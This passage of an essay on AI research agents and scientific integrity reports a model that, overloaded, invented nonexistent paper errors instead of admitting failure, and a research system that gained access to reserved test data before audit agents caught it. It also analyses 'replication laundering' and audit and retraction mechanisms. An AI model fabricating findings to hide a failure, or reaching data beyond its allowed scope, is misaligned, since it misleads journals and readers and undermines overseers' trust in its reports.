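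Language models can also produce false accusations. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted spelling mistakes, reversed meanings and absurd insertions in academic papers and asked a model to find them. When the model had too many documents to check at once, it produced a fluent list of errors that did not exist instead of reporting that it had failed. A journal that acted on such a list could warn readers about sound papers.

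### Replication laundering and the amplification index

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan argues that AI systems could make the spread of a false claim look like confirmation. One agent publishes a claim, and a second agent cites it as evidence and repeats it as though it had been confirmed. Chauhan calls this replication laundering. A reader sees two papers that agree, but at most one experiment was done. Human authors can do the same thing, as Greenberg found with the belief about beta amyloid, but agents could do it much faster.

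Nobody appears to have documented a false result passing from one research agent's paper to another's and then on through several more. Agents do publish claims that other agents can retrieve, but Chauhan concedes that replication laundering is "supported structurally rather than directly". Such a chain may have occurred unnoticed, since few people have looked for one and many agents' papers don't list the system that wrote them.

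Chauhan also presents the invented references GPTZero found as a small example of the related problem of AI systems treating one another's output as independent evidence. The references show that authors and reviewers failed to check sources, but they don't show that one system relied on another's claim.

Chauhan tries to estimate how much AI systems could distort the evidence, starting with the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap mainly concerns the failure to publish negative results, but fabricated positive results would widen it too.

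Chauhan then multiplies three factors, for the bias added when an AI system retrieves papers, writes about them and reviews the result:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

Chauhan chose the three factors in this amplification index with other studies in mind, but did not measure them in any research agent. The retrieval factor of 1.4, for instance, draws partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Chauhan acknowledges that this difference isn't the same as a factor of 1.4. The null result gap also already includes this publication bias, so using it again for retrieval risks counting it twice.

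The index can't show that an AI system reduces bias, because Chauhan defines every factor as at least 1. The right factor for an agent that searched for failed replications or excluded retracted papers might be below 1. Chauhan says the conclusion holds even with three factors of 1.1, which multiply to 1.33, but this doesn't test the conclusion, because any factors above 1 would lead to it.

Applying the index to the gap is also a problem. Chauhan multiplies the gap of 0.56 by the index of 2.18 to get 1.22, and uses the same symbol for this product as for the index. Chauhan explains that 1.22 isn't a probability, but the gap is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. If 36% of psychology's hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, only 1.14 times the original, even if the literature presents every hypothesis as successful.

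A more workable version would apply the factor to the odds. In a literature with 92% positive results, the odds are 11.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96% positive, so the gap grows only from 0.56 to 0.60. If the literature were evenly divided, the same factor would turn 50% into 69%. AI systems would then do the most damage on questions where the published evidence is mixed, because there is more contrary evidence to lose. But this version still depends on factors nobody has measured.

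### Why agents' errors could be easier to correct

Many human frauds lasted because other people couldn't examine the original work. Schön's devices had broken or gone missing, and scientists who failed to find Anversa's stem cells could be told that they lacked the skill. Much of an AI agent's work is computation, so another agent can rerun the code and compare the results. The work can also come with a complete record linking each result to the data, code and run that produced it.

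*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves a checkpoint at every step. Separate audit agents can search these records, trace a claim to its evidence or repeat an analysis. When the researchers inserted errors into the records, an audit agent scored 96.5% on a measure that combines how many of the errors it found with how many of its reports were right. People who used audit agents were also much better at finding inserted errors than people with only the paper and code.

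The audit agents also found that the system, while developing a model, had gained access to the test data reserved for measuring its final performance. The researchers found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and reran the affected work. By contrast, hardly any authors who had relied on Sato's retracted trials corrected their papers.

The developers tested their own system, and inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The team also controlled all the work that depended on the mistake. If other groups had already built on the results, someone would have had to find those groups and persuade them to rerun their work too.

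Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without the seeds, which are the starting values for a program's random choices, the same code can give different results. This lack of records should be fixable, because agents' sessions already record failed attempts and design decisions as text. However, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) notes that no standard procedure preserves these records as part of the published work.

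Even with full records, automatic checking leaves many numbers for people to check. Of the 85 numbers that Alfaqeeh's program certified, 78 came from the right result. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were sound too. A journal could use the program to decide which numbers need a closer look, but shouldn't treat an uncertified number as false.

Rerunning code also has limits. It would expose a number that the code never produced, but it would repeat a mistake in the design. If test data had leaked into the model's training in the first run, they would leak again in the second and produce the same inflated score. Checking work on patients, animals or chemicals also requires new experiments, which cost far more than rerunning a program.

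Mathematics offers the strongest checks. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Human mathematicians read the argument, and a computer checked a version written in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that another proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. This second proof independently confirmed the result, whereas replication laundering only appears to provide such confirmation.

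Corrections could also reach agents faster than people. Emailing human authors, as RetractoBot did, made no measurable difference. An archive for agents could attach a notice to a false result, show that notice whenever the result came up in a search, and block new work that relied on the result. If the archive recorded which papers had used each result, it could also have the affected analyses rerun. Agents have no careers to protect, and rerunning the analyses might take hours instead of weeks.

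Developers would have to build these rules into their systems, and separate archives would have to share their notices. Chauhan proposes scoring agents on how they handle retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all papers used as support).

An agent that relied on 50 papers, one of them retracted, would score 0.98. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retracted papers are rare. The score would therefore be useful mainly on subjects with many retractions. Chauhan also wants developers to disclose whether their agents can retrieve earlier machine-written reports. In the paper's example, a system excludes its own reports from later searches until a person has audited them.

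None of this helps until someone discovers that a result is false, which took years in most of the human cases. A mistaken notice would also spread as fast as a correct one, so an archive that removed results automatically would need a way to restore them.
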